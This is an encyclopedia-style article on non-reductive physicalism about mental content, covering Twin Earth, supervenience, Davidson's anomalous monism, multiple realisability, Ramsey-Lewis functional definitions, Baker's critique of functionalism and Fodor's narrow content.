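# Non-reductive physicalism about mental content

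## Beliefs, their content and what a reduction would be

Non-reductive physicalism about mental content is the view that people have beliefs and desires, that having them requires nothing beyond the physical, such as a soul or a special mental substance, and that nobody can restate in physical terms what a belief is about. Reductionists think that such a restatement must exist if beliefs are real at all. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose work set much of the agenda here, wrote, "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Other opponents accept Fodor's conditional, doubt that anyone will find the "something else", and conclude that nobody believes or wants anything. Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, call that conclusion intentional irrealism and argue that it does not follow.

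### Attitude, content and brain state

When a woman takes an umbrella as she leaves the house, we ordinarily explain this by saying that she believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. Philosophers call states such as believing, wanting, hoping and fearing *propositional attitudes*, which are mental states that speakers report with a that-clause, as in "she believes that it is raining". The *content* of an attitude is what the attitude represents, and is given by the that-clause.

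Attitude and content vary independently. The woman believes that it is raining, while her neighbour, who has a dry garden, only hopes so, so their attitudes differ but the content is the same. Content is also not tied to one language. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Galileo would have expressed his belief in Italian, yet he and an English speaker who thinks that the earth moves believe the same thing. A belief is supposed to represent the world as it is, and it is true if it does and false if it doesn't. A desire sets a standard for the world to meet, so it is satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false.

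The explanation in the umbrella story leaves out a third ingredient, the physical state of the woman's brain as she reaches for the handle. People explained one another's actions by beliefs and desires long before anyone suspected that the brain had much to do with them. But something in her head presumably moved her arm, and most philosophers now take explanations by belief and desire to be causal. An account of how the brain state relates to the attitude may still leave open what gives the attitude its content.

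The aboutness of mental states is called *intentionality*, which has no special connection to acting on purpose. Aboutness is hard to place among physical relations, partly because people can think about things that don't exist. A child can want a unicorn even though there are no unicorns, whereas she can get wet only if there is actual water. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, explains why this is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain representation by causation, because a merely possible animal has no effects, even though a picture can resemble one.

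A related difficulty is that a theory of content must leave room for error, so it has to pick out, from the many causes of a thought, the ones the thought is about. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* describes someone who sees a cow in bad conditions and mistakenly thinks it is a horse. Both cows and horses can cause thoughts of this sort, so if the content of a thought were simply whatever causes it, the content here would be *horse or cow*, and she would be right.

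### Role, realisation and inner sentences

In the first half of the twentieth century, logical behaviourists such as Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel tried to translate talk of the mind into talk of observable behaviour. On this view, believing that it is raining is roughly being disposed to carry an umbrella outdoors. But someone with this belief will carry an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, remembers where she left it and thinks it will help. These are also attitudes, so a definition that mentions them still uses mental vocabulary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that the project failed for this reason.

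The successor idea includes the other attitudes in its account of belief. The *functional role* of a state is the pattern of its typical causes and effects, including its relations to other inner states. The switch in a thermostat has the simple role of turning the heating on when the room gets cold. A metal strip that bends as it cools can play that role, and so can a chip. *Realisation* is the relation between a functional state and the physical state that plays its role in a given system, so the strip realises the role in one thermostat and the chip in another. A belief has a more complex role. Perception typically produces beliefs, which combine to produce further beliefs and, together with desires, produce action. Some pattern of neural activity plays this role in the woman, and a quite different physical state might play it in another creature, a possibility known as multiple realisability.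 This describes what makes a state a belief rather than a desire, but does not yet explain what makes it the belief that it is *raining*.

Beliefs can be counted by type or by token. The word "rain" printed twice on a page is one type of word and two tokens of it. If the woman and the postman both believe that it is raining, they share one type of belief, but each has a separate token of it. A physicalist can therefore hold that some physical state realises each token belief while denying that any single physical type corresponds to the belief type. Readers have conventions for counting two printed marks as the same letter, but it is harder to say what would make two brain states count as the same type.

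Fodor's own account of how a brain could have attitudes is the *language of thought*, a hypothesis he introduced in a 1975 book of that name. On this view, thinking operates on inner sentences with grammatical structure, which the brain encodes much as a computer's memory encodes a text. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* adds that these are not sentences of English or any other spoken language, and that thinkers cannot observe them by introspection. The usual metaphor is a "belief box", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) traces to Stephen Schiffer. The woman believes that it is raining because a sentence with that meaning is in her belief box. Her neighbour, who hopes that it is raining, has a sentence with the same meaning in his hope box. The boxes stand for functional roles, not places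 in the brain. A false belief is a false sentence in the belief box.

The hypothesis is attractive because of *syntax*, the type and structure of a symbol apart from its meaning. A machine can take "if A then B" together with "A" and write down "B" without understanding any of the three, and whenever the first two are true, so is the third. A physical process that responds only to the structure of inner sentences could therefore lead a thinker from truths to other truths. How the sentences get their meaning is a separate problem. On Fodor's formula, believing that it is raining requires an inner sentence that *means that* it is raining, and a reduction has to do without expressions like "means that".

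### What content depends on

Physicalists want to say that the mental depends wholly on the physical without matching each mental type with a physical one. Many have used the notion of *supervenience* to do this since Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970. One set of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. Her copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, so these supervene on the microphysical make-up of the canvas. Being painted by El Greco and having a certain price do not.

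The supervenience claim is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, "there can be no difference" may mean only that the laws of nature rule the difference out, and even a dualist, who thinks the mind is non-physical, can agree that the mental supervenes on the physical in that sense. Physicalists need the stronger reading, on which a mental difference without a physical one is impossible under any laws. Second, supervenience means that two sets of properties vary together, but it doesn't explain why they do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the area of a circle and the length of its radius each supervene on the other, though they cannot each fix the other.

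In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) argues that what a word applies to depends on more than the speaker's inner state. His argument turned most philosophers against the view that, if content supervenes on the physical, the relevant physical facts are facts about the thinker's brain. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is like Earth in nearly every respect and even has speakers of English. The liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes there has a long chemical formula, different from H₂O, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell it from water. In 1750, when chemists on neither planet could have analysed the liquid, Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ lives on Twin Earth. Oscar₂ is Oscar₁'s exact duplicate in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue, and both use the word "water". Putnam argues that even then Oscar₁'s word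 applied to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, and that later chemists found out what the two words had applied to all along.

Putnam's conclusion was about words, but his reasoning also applies to beliefs. If both men look at the same glass of XYZ and each thinks the thought he would express by "that is water", Oscar₁ is mistaken and Oscar₂ is not. Since one thought is false and the other true, they have different truth conditions and therefore different content, although nothing inside the two men differs. Content that depends partly on the thinker's surroundings is *broad content*. *Narrow content* is fixed by the thinker's inner states alone, so it is whatever content the two Oscars' thoughts share. (Putnam himself applied "wide" and "narrow" to psychological states. For example, jealousy in the wide sense requires that the person one is jealous of exists.) The surroundings that matter include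 other speakers. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he used the word "elm", it applied only to elms.

It is less clear whether narrow content is really content. Stich and Laurence define the narrow counterpart of a belief as what everyone who holds that belief shares with all their physical duplicates. This method works for any belief, but it starts from broad content and provides no independent statement of what the duplicates think. What the Oscars share does not seem to be true or false of the glass until one specifies which planet the thinker comes from.

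Broad content is compatible with physicalism. A perfect copy of a $100 bill is still counterfeit if the right printers didn't make it, and nobody infers from this that money is non-physical. But the physical facts on which content supervenes must include many facts about the thinker's surroundings and the world's past. Stich and Laurence imagine a physical duplicate of the present world, complete with fossils, that came into being a few seconds ago. Nobody in it has a belief about Julius Caesar, because he never existed there.

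### Three demands for a reduction

Philosophers agree that reduction requires supervenience. Whether supervenience is enough depends on what a reduction is supposed to provide, and they have disagreed about that.

Some philosophers take a reduction to require that mental types be identical to physical types, as water is to H₂O. The belief that it is raining would then be a certain type of physical state, and scientists would discover which. Boghossian regards such an identity as out of the question for intentional properties, and the best-known reason for agreeing with him is multiple realisability. Failure to find an identity would also give us little reason to doubt that beliefs exist. Stich and Laurence remark that couches, wars and famines exist even though nobody expects science to uncover their hidden essence.

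A reductionist might also demand definitions that follow from the meaning of mental terms, as "unmarried man" follows from the meaning of "bachelor". The behaviourists sought such definitions and failed to find them. But definitions of this kind are rare for any vocabulary. Fodor himself held that attempts at them "practically always fail", and no one has a satisfactory definition even of "pig". A reductionist who required them for mental terms would be applying a standard that most other terms do not meet.

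Most of the debate concerns a third demand, which is to state a sufficient condition for having a given content without using intentional or semantic words such as "believes", "refers to" or "means that". In 1984 Fodor wanted a condition both necessary and sufficient for one thing to represent another. Stich and Laurence document that by 1987 he was asking only for sufficient conditions. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf describes the field's aim in much the same way and doubts that anyone will achieve it.

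Boghossian explains why a physicalist might feel obliged to look for such a condition. If intentional properties supervene on physical ones, then for every intentional property a person has, there is a physical property that guarantees it. Some configuration of molecules would guarantee that a person believes Lully was a better composer than Purcell. On its own, this is baffling, because the two properties seem unrelated. It would no longer be baffling if we could *recognise* a physical condition as sufficient for the belief.

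This argument depends heavily on the word "recognise". Supervenience alone establishes very little, because the property that guarantees the woman's belief may be no simpler than a complete physical description of her, her surroundings and their history, and such a description does not show which parts of it make her belief a belief about rain. Sufficient conditions are also too easy to find. Stich and Laurence give an example: if something is Laurence's most recent utterance of "Madonna is daring", then it is about Madonna. This condition contains no semantic word, but it explains nothing. A *reduction of content* worth arguing over therefore has to be a general statement, free of intentional and semantic terms, of what *makes* a state have the content it has. A non-reductive physicalist can grant that the physical facts together guarantee that the woman believes it is raining, but she denies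 that there is any such general statement.

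## Realism about belief without reduction of content

A non-reductive physicalist about content holds four theses together.

1. *Realism*: people have beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes, and these attitudes explain what people do.
2. *Functional role*: a state is a belief rather than a desire because of its functional role.
3. *Dependence*: every attitude depends wholly on the physical, so two possible situations that are physically alike in every respect cannot differ in what anyone believes or wants.
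4. *Irreducibility*: there is no general statement, free of intentional and semantic terms, of what makes a state the belief that *p*, where *p* stands for a content such as that it is raining.

The role thesis concerns only the attitude. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the standard functionalist pattern: if someone desires that P and believes that doing Q will bring P about, she will do Q, all else equal. The pattern is the same whatever P and Q are. In *Comparison Shopping in the Philosophy of Mind*, Adams quotes Fodor's remark that functionalism is "neutral, hence uninformative" about how states with propositional content can be causes.

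Philosophers often use "non-reductive" for a broader view than the irreducibility thesis. According to Baker's *Non‐Reductive Materialism* (2009), non-reductive materialists hold that the mental is part of the material world and that mental properties have effects without being reducible to physical properties. Someone could accept all this and still expect to find a causal condition for content, stated without words like "means" or "about".

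### Whether the four theses are consistent

In *Mental Events*, Davidson uses an analogy from logic to argue that the physical facts could fix what everyone believes even if no one, however patient, could write down how they do it. In a formal language that contains some arithmetic and can describe its own sentences as strings of symbols, two sentences with the same symbols in the same order cannot differ in truth value, so truth supervenes on syntax. Yet Alfred Tarski proved that, if the language is consistent, no predicate expressible in it applies to all and only its true sentences. So no syntactic formula, however complex, picks out exactly the true sentences, even though we can identify any one of them by spelling it.

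The example refutes the general inference from supervenience to reduction. It doesn't show that belief resembles truth in this respect, and Davidson warns against pressing the analogy. There may be only finitely many mental events. If so, a very long list of physical descriptions joined by "or" would apply to exactly the events in which someone comes to believe that it is raining. Davidson argues that such a list would not be a law, because it would give us no reason to expect anything of a case that wasn't on it. It also would not reduce content, because it would not state what the listed events have in common.

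Melnyk (2008) raises a harder problem for the position in *Can Physicalism Be Non-Reductive?*, arguing that supervenience is too weak to make anyone a physicalist because it leaves open why the physical facts necessitate the mental ones. G. E. Moore, for example, thought that goodness supervened on natural properties but was itself non-natural. If it is a brute fact that physical conditions necessitate beliefs, then beliefs could likewise be entirely distinct from the physical. The physicalist therefore needs an explanation, and Melnyk contends that every explanation suggested so far is reductive.

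Melnyk favours an explanation by realisation. For a car engine to be on is for it to be in some state that explains why the car moves when it is in gear with the brakes off and the pedal down. In a given engine, the laws of physics and the surrounding physical conditions ensure that a particular physical state meets this specification, so the physical facts explain why the engine is on.

Applied to content, this gives the non-reductive physicalist an awkward choice. The belief that it is raining would need its own specification. If the specification contains no intentional or semantic terms, it is the kind of reduction that the irreducibility thesis rules out. If it contains a phrase such as "represents that it is raining", we can't show from the laws of physics alone that any brain state meets it. The physicalist might reply that explanation can go case by case. Someone who knew all about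 a woman's brain, surroundings and history might see why *this* state of hers is about rain, without a formula that covers every possible believer. But that observer would be relying on a prior grasp of what it is for a state to be about rain, and Melnyk wants an explanation that starts from the physical facts alone. The four theses don't contradict one another, but anyone who holds them all asserts a dependence that she cannot yet explain in the way Melnyk demands.

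### What the rivals deny

According to a review of the essay collection *Being Reduced* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, it was a kind of orthodoxy in the 1980s that philosophers had to choose between reducing the mental and eliminating it. Eliminativists deny realism about belief. Paul Churchland, the best-known eliminativist, would discard belief and desire as posits of a failed and outdated framework, according to McLaughlin and Cohen's summary in *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Mind* (2023). An eliminativist can accept the irreducibility thesis and use it as a premise.

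Instrumentalists also reject realism, or at least its claim that attitudes explain what people do. They treat talk of beliefs and desires as a way to predict behaviour by assuming that people are rational. Adams reads Daniel Dennett this way, though Dennett has described his view as a mild realism. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, uses arguments from Dennett and Baker against what she calls Fodor's "hyper-realist" conception of mental states. One can reject that conception without thinking of beliefs as useful fictions.

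Dualists deny that the mental depends on the physical, though some of them, unlike Descartes, believe in laws that connect mental with physical events. Emergentists are harder to place because they agree that thinkers consist entirely of physical parts but hold that fundamental laws beyond those of physics give some arrangements of these parts mental properties. If those laws had been different, the same arrangements could have existed without the mental properties, so emergentists deny dependence in the strong sense that physicalism requires.

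Reductive physicalists can reject irreducibility in different ways. Mid-twentieth-century type-identity theorists held that thinking it is time for lunch is a certain type of brain state. A functionalist can deny this and still look for a causal condition for content.

### Davidson's argument for anomalous monism

Davidson's route to irreducibility begins with an apparent contradiction between three premises:

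- *Interaction*: at least some mental events cause physical events or are effects of them.
- *Cause and law*: wherever one event causes another, a strict law, that is, a law without exceptions, covers the two.
- *Anomalism*: there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

If someone sank the battleship *Bismarck*, for instance, their perceptions, calculations and decisions caused a bodily movement, which caused the ship to sink. The first two premises seem to imply that a strict law connects decisions with physical events, but the third implies that there is no such law.

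Davidson removes the conflict by distinguishing events from descriptions of them. One event causes another no matter how they are described, but events fall under a law only when described in suitable terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* illustrates the distinction with a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the day's most newsworthy event, then the day's most newsworthy event caused the bridge to collapse, although this description does not explain why the bridge collapsed.

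Suppose that a decision causes an arm to move. Some strict law covers these two events, but by the anomalism premise that law cannot describe the first event as a decision. The decision must therefore have another description that fits the law. Davidson argues that only physics can be expected to provide a closed system of strict laws, since too many things outside the mind affect what happens in it. So the decision has a physical description, which makes it a physical event. He calls the resulting view *anomalous monism*. It holds that every mental event that interacts with the physical is itself a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. Earlier identity theorists had expected to support the identity of mental and physical events by discovering such laws, whereas Davidson uses the absence of these laws as a premise.

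Davidson concedes that he has no proof that strict psychophysical laws are absent, but he offers a comparison with measurement. We can assign lengths to things only if *longer than* is transitive, so that whenever one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. Someone who seemed to find three rods that broke this rule might suspect her test, or doubt that the rods were rigid, but she could not drop the rule and go on talking about length. In Davidson's view, we can likewise attribute attitudes to a person only within a framework of rationality. We make sense of her beliefs by finding them largely consistent with one another and with what she wants and does, and we revise our attributions as more evidence comes in. This standard doesn't apply to physical descriptions. A strict law would tie the attribution of a belief to physical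 evidence whether or not the belief made sense in light of the others, and Davidson thinks that we would then no longer be talking about belief.

These remarks have been difficult to turn into a working argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the interdependence of attitudes cannot be enough, because systems of measurement have it too. Jaegwon Kim, a leading critic of non-reductive physicalism, suggests a reconstruction that relies on the difference between necessary and contingent laws. Suppose it is a necessary truth that anyone who believes that *p*, and that *p* entails *q*, also believes that *q*. If strict laws matched each of these beliefs with a physical state, a merely contingent law of physics would explain why the third belief accompanies the other two, and the principle of rationality would be contingent as well. But this reconstruction needs a strict law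 of thought. Davidson denies that there are any, and people do sometimes fail to draw the conclusion. John McDowell starts instead from the idea that nobody can write down everything that rationality requires. The encyclopedia replies that this limits what we can state about how people *ought* to think, while psychophysical laws would describe how they *do* think.

If the anomalism premise is nonetheless true, no theory can give an exceptionless physical condition for believing that it is raining, because that would amount to a strict law linking the physical to the mental. But Davidson allows rough generalisations between the two, so a reductionist could offer a condition that holds only other things being equal. She would then have to explain that qualification without mentioning the thinker's other beliefs.

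The identity of events does not establish the dependence thesis. Melnyk reports Kim's objection that, on Davidson's view, one event simply has two properties, a mental one and a physical one, and that this tells us nothing about how they are related. A dualist about properties could agree. Davidson fills the gap by adding supervenience as a further claim, which brings back the question of what explains it. (Whether the mental properties do any causal work is a separate dispute, to which Kim's causal exclusion argument belongs.)

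### Multiple realisability

A second argument for irreducibility starts from multiple realisability. Putnam argued this way in the 1960s, with pain as the usual example. Fodor's "Special Sciences" (1974) extended the argument to the sciences other than physics. Both had in mind a view of reduction that Melnyk calls neo-Nagelian, after the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. On this view, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow from the other's laws together with statements identifying each kind in the first theory with a kind in the second. To reduce psychology to neuroscience in this way, we would need a single type of neural state that occurs in everything that feels pain.

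Fodor accepts that every event that falls under the laws of psychology is a physical event and falls under the laws of physics. But according to Bermúdez and Cahen's (2020) reconstruction of his argument in *Fodor on multiple realizability and nonreductive physicalism*, psychological kinds are functional kinds, so physically very different creatures can share them. Fodor thought it likely that humans and cats do, and that Martians would if there were any. In that case no physical kind corresponds to the psychological one, and the reduction of psychology to physics fails even if everything involved is physical.

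One empirical criticism comes from Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, whose work Bermúdez and Cahen discuss. They argue that physical variety alone doesn't amount to different realisations. Two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one titanium, pull corks in the same way. Different realisations must perform the same function through different mechanisms, such as a lever in one corkscrew and a rack and pinion in the other. Octopuses and humans seem to fail this test. Their eyes contain different pigments, but this difference also changes their function, because it leaves octopuses colour-blind. Octopuses also lack the receptors for painful heat and cold, and they don't react to extreme cold as we do. Polger and Shapiro argue that the similarities between their pain and ours correspond to the receptors that both species have.

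Bermúdez and Cahen accept these criticisms and ask whether the argument would survive if it were limited to variation within one species. Many different patterns of neural firing do seem to realise the same kind of mental event in humans. They reply that broader properties, such as the average firing rate of a population of neurons, are more plausible realisers than individual firing patterns, and that these properties favour reduction. This is a serious challenge for pain and perception. It has less force for beliefs with broad content, because neurons could fire at the same average rate in both Oscars while only one of them had beliefs about H₂O.

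Kim's objection accepts that pain has different physical bases in different species. Suppose that pain occurs in exactly those creatures that are in human neural state N₁, or octopus state N₂, or some further state. A reductionist might identify pain with this disjunction, and Fodor would answer that a disjunction of unrelated physical states is not a kind fit for laws. Kim argues that pain would then be unfit for laws too. He compares it to jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all our samples happened to be jadeite, they would give us no reason to expect the same of nephrite, so we couldn't confirm a law about jade from them. If pain goes with a disjunction as mixed as this one, studying human pain should teach us as little about octopus pain. Kim concludes that either pain is not a scientific kind, or it divides into human pain, octopus pain and so on, each of which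 reduces locally to the neuroscience of its own species.

Fodor replied that if psychologists find generalisations that hold across differently built creatures, they have evidence that the functional kind supports laws, however mixed its realisers. Nothing comparable holds of jadeite and nephrite. This seems right about the evidence, but it doesn't explain why unrelated mechanisms should obey the same psychological law, and Fodor admitted that he didn't know. Natural selection and learning may be part of the answer, since both can fit different mechanisms to the same task. Local reductions have a separate problem. Melnyk notes that after an injury, the brain can recruit new regions to perform the damaged region's functions. If realisers vary this much, "local" may have to mean one person at one time, and a reduction on that scale would not explain what two people who share a belief have in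 common.

Even if all of Kim's arguments against non-reductive physicalism failed, content might still be reducible. A thermostat's switch is also multiply realisable, yet we can say what makes something such a switch without using words like "means". Likewise, the belief that it is raining could have many physical realisations that all meet one general causal condition for having that content.

### Fodor, Antony and Baker

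Fodor was a realist about the attitudes and denied that psychological kinds are physical kinds, so philosophers rightly classify him as a non-reductive physicalist in the usual sense. He was nonetheless a reductionist about content, since he sought a naturalistic condition for it. His work therefore supports realism and the autonomy of psychology, but not the irreducibility of content.

Louise Antony's position is similar in this respect. She defends non-reductive materialism against Churchland in the volume McLaughlin and Cohen edited. According to the introduction, she adopts a functionalist version, on which a state might count as pain because bodily damage causes it and it causes cries and avoidance, whatever realises it physically. She argues that this view upholds both the reality of psychological states and their importance in causal explanation, which she calls *psychological realism*.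 It also preserves the *autonomy of psychology*, the distinctness of psychological explanations from those of neuroscience. This functionalism does not require emergence, because a physical state can play a causal role without any fundamental laws beyond those of physics. Her research also aims at a naturalistic account of meaning, so her non-reductive materialism does not deny that content has one.

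Lynne Rudder Baker defends the irreducibility of content in *Saving Belief* (1987), which examines the work of Fodor, Stich, Churchland and Dennett, among others. In Part I, she argues that intentional concepts cannot be reduced to concepts that are neither intentional nor semantic. An eliminativist could welcome that result, so in Part II she argues that we cannot do without intentional concepts in any attempt to know things. Part II includes a chapter on "the threat of cognitive suicide" and another on instrumentalism. Baker concludes that intentional concepts need no foundation in physicalism.

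Baker nevertheless criticizes the position as most of its defenders understand it. In *Belief without reification* (1995), she uses the name *Standard View* for the thesis that beliefs, if there are any, are or are constituted by brain states. *In Defense of the Standard View* (Von Eckardt and Poland 2000) quotes a fuller wording from the same book, which adds that attitudes may be "realized in" brain states. This wording covers functionalists who deny that any type of belief is identical with a type of brain state but think that a brain state plays each belief's role. The phrase "if there are any" covers eliminativists, who can agree that beliefs would have to be brain states and deny that the brain contains any. Baker therefore attributes the Standard View to reductive, non-reductive and eliminative materialists.

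Baker holds that believing something is a state of the whole person, a view she calls practical realism. This conflicts with the role thesis, which functionalists take to describe an inner state with its own causes and effects. The dependence thesis doesn't require such a state, because the physical facts it concerns include facts outside the brain. Someone could therefore reject inner belief states, as Baker does, and still hold that beliefs are real, that they depend wholly on the physical, and that their content is irreducible.

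## How far a functional definition reaches content

The circularity that defeated the behaviourists also threatens functionalists, since the functional role of a belief includes its relations to other attitudes. Bealer, in *An Inconsistency in Functionalism*, points out that a definition of desire has to mention belief, and vice versa. The usual solution is to define both at once.

### The Ramsey-Lewis method

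The technique for giving functional definitions is named after Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. Ramsey wanted to eliminate theoretical terms from science, not to define them. Bealer, in *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, traces the technique's use for definitions to a 1966 paper by R. M. Martin, and Putnam and Lewis adopted the idea within a few years.

We begin with a theory in ordinary mental vocabulary. A very small one will do for the woman with the umbrella:

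1. Rain in front of her open eyes causes her to believe that it is raining.
2. Getting soaked causes her to want to stay dry.
3. Believing that it is raining and wanting to stay dry together cause her to take an umbrella when she goes out.

Next, we replace each mental term with a variable, using the same variable wherever the term occurs. Let X replace "believing that it is raining" and Y replace "wanting to stay dry":

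1. Rain in front of her open eyes causes her to be in X.
2. Getting soaked causes her to be in Y.
3. X and Y together cause her to take an umbrella when she goes out.

We can abbreviate these three clauses as T(X, Y). If the original theory is true, there are states X and Y for which T(X, Y) holds, and we can read off two definitions:

- She believes that it is raining if and only if ∃X∃Y (T(X, Y) and she is in X).
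- She wants to stay dry if and only if ∃X∃Y (T(X, Y) and she is in Y).

The symbols "∃X∃Y" mean "there are states X and Y such that". The definitions mention rain, eyes and umbrellas, but no attitudes. Each state's identity still depends partly on the other, but the other now appears only as a variable, so the definitions are no longer circular. A physicalist can add that X and Y must be physical states, which may differ from one creature to another.

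A functional definition based on a very small theory is too easy to satisfy. McCullagh (2000), in *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, gives the example of the claim that George sees everything near him. If we replace "sees" with a variable, we get the claim that George bears some physical relation to everything near him. Nearness is such a relation, so the claim doesn't distinguish seeing something from being near it. Functionalists therefore have in mind a comprehensive psychological theory with so many clauses that only the right states could fit them all.

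### A term for each belief, or one for believing

We treated "believing that it is raining" as a single term and replaced all of it with X, so the word "rain" has no separate role in the term. If functionalists do this for every belief, they will need another variable, with its own clauses, for the belief that it is snowing, and so on for every other belief. Since there is no limit to what people can believe, the theory would never be complete. It would also miss patterns that depend on content. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, will tend to conclude that the match is off. The same goes for any other pair of beliefs related in this way, but a theory with a separate term for each belief would have to list every case. A reduction of content requires a general statement of what makes a state the belief that *p*, and even a complete list would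 not provide one.

The alternative is to treat "believes" as a relation between a person and a *proposition*, which is what a that-clause stands for. The theory can then include general principles about belief, desire and action that hold whatever the contents are. If the variables R and S replace "believes" and "wants", the definition becomes:

- x believes *q* if and only if ∃R∃S (T(R, S) and x bears R to *q*).

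One definition now covers every belief, but *q* appears on both sides of it. We have said what a relation must be like to count as believing, but not how a pattern of neural activity relates the woman to the proposition that it is raining rather than the proposition that it is snowing. Neurons have physical relations to muscles and, less directly, to raindrops, but it is not clear what a physical relation to a proposition would be.

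Hartry Field took up this problem in "Mental Representation" (1978) and proposed dividing the belief relation in two. On his account, a person believes that *p* if and only if she believes\* an inner sentence that means that *p*. Field thought that functionalists could define believing\*, because an inner sentence is physical and its effects can depend on its structure. In the usual metaphor, to believe\* a sentence is to have it in one's belief box. People can build indefinitely many sentences from a limited vocabulary, so a theory of the boxes can be finite. It can also describe the inference about the match as an operation on any two sentences of the right form.

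What the sentence means is a separate question, and the answer also applies to hopes and desires, since the same sentence can be in any of the boxes. The dissertation *Three Views of Language* describes a common further condition, that the explanation of what inner sentences mean should not appeal to meaning in a public language such as English. This condition matters to anyone who thinks that English words get their meaning from what speakers believe and intend, because for them an account of belief that relied on English would be circular.

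Someone could know exactly which sentences are in the woman's belief box without knowing that one of them is about rain. But a functionalist might hope to do without a separate account of what beliefs are about, because on their view having the right causes and effects makes an inner state a belief about rain.

### Baker's argument from shared functional states

Baker (1985), in *A Farewell to Functionalism*, argues against this hope. She calls a view functionalist if it defines psychological states by causal relations among sensory inputs, inner states and behavioural outputs, in terms that ultimately apply to automata. Her claim is that beliefs identified by that-clauses cannot be functional states in this sense, "on pain of contradiction". The core of the reasoning is short:

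1. If believing that *p* is the same thing as being in functional state F, then everyone in F believes that *p*.
2. Two thinkers can both be in F although only one of them believes that *p*.
3. So believing that *p* is not the same thing as being in F.

Anyone who accepted the identity and the second premise would have to say that one of the thinkers both believes and does not believe that *p*.

The first premise is trivial, so the dispute is about the second. The two Oscars are one case in its favour, and *Content and Context* (Baker 1994) describes another. The English word "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Baker imagines a community with a word that sounds the same but applies only to jadeite. An English speaker has a physical duplicate in that community, and neither knows that there are two minerals. When each looks at a piece of nephrite and thinks the thought she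 would express by "The stone is jade", the English speaker is right and her duplicate is wrong. Yet they share every inner state, along with its sensory causes and its effects on their muscles.

Tyler Burge's best-known example extends the point to a case of misunderstanding. A man who doesn't know that arthritis affects only the joints falsely believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge then supposes that the man is the same internally, but that people around him use "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general. His belief would then have a different content and could be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, Burge offers similar examples about sofas and contracts, so the argument isn't confined to substances with a hidden chemical nature.

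Gabriel Segal rejects Burge's description of the case. He thinks that someone who believes arthritis can occur in the thigh lacks the concept of arthritis and has some other concept that he mistakenly associates with the word. The man would then believe the same thing in both situations, and the case would not support Baker's second premise. This is plausible for a thinker who has misunderstood a word, but less so for Oscar₁ in 1750, who understood "water" as well as anyone then alive. For such cases, Segal instead points out that people have reasoned and acted on thoughts about phlogiston and ghosts, though nothing in the environment provided the content. But this shows at most that some concepts don't depend on what is around the thinker.

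Functionalists can also avoid the argument by allowing a functional role to extend beyond the body. The first clause of the umbrella theory mentioned rain, not retinal stimulation. If rain is H₂O, the corresponding states of the two Oscars have different causes and therefore different roles. Baker's argument doesn't apply to roles this wide, because her definition of functionalism excludes them. But the functionalist must then specify which of a state's many outside causes matter to its content. In Burge's example, the relevant difference is what other people mean by "arthritis", and a reduction cannot use the word "mean". Without a physical description of that difference, the functionalist still needs Field's second account, now as part of the definition of a role.

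### Narrow content as a function from contexts

A functionalist can also accept Baker's conclusion about broad content and hold that functional states fix narrow content. Fodor worked out a version of this reply in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He took the narrow content of a thought to be a function in the mathematical sense, which assigns a broad content to each context in which someone might have the thought. If f is the narrow content of the thought that both Oscars express by "Water is wet", then:

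- f(Earth) = that water is wet
- f(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

A context has to include the surroundings in which the thinker acquired the concept, because if Oscar₁ were suddenly moved to Twin Earth, his thoughts would still be about water, at least for a while. Two thoughts have the same narrow content if they have the same broad content as each other in every context. This removes the contradiction. Baker's two thinkers are in the same functional state and have the same narrow content, but they believe different things because their contexts differ.

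Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, cites Baker for two objections to this reply, that narrow content isn't really content and that nobody can express it. The thought the Oscars share can't be that water is wet, since Oscar₂ doesn't think that, or that XYZ is wet, since Oscar₁ doesn't. Fodor wanted narrow content so that psychologists could state laws about it, and it is hard to see how they could if no that-clause expresses it.

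Fodor replied that we can indicate the shared content by mentioning the sentence "Water is wet" without using it to say what the Oscars think. Stich makes this more systematic by writing [*p*] for the content that people who believe that *p* share with their physical duplicates. This notation can give odd results. Suppose that pots are typically made of aluminium in the south of a country and of molybdenum in the north, where people call molybdenum "aluminium". Two physical duplicates named Sam, one from each region, say, "Pots are typically made of aluminium." Southern Sam's belief is about aluminium and Northern Sam's is about molybdenum, but on Stich's definition each of them believes both that [pots are typically made of aluminium] and that [pots are typically made of molybdenum]. Stich finds this unsurprising and concludes that Fodor needn't worry that the shared content is inexpressible.

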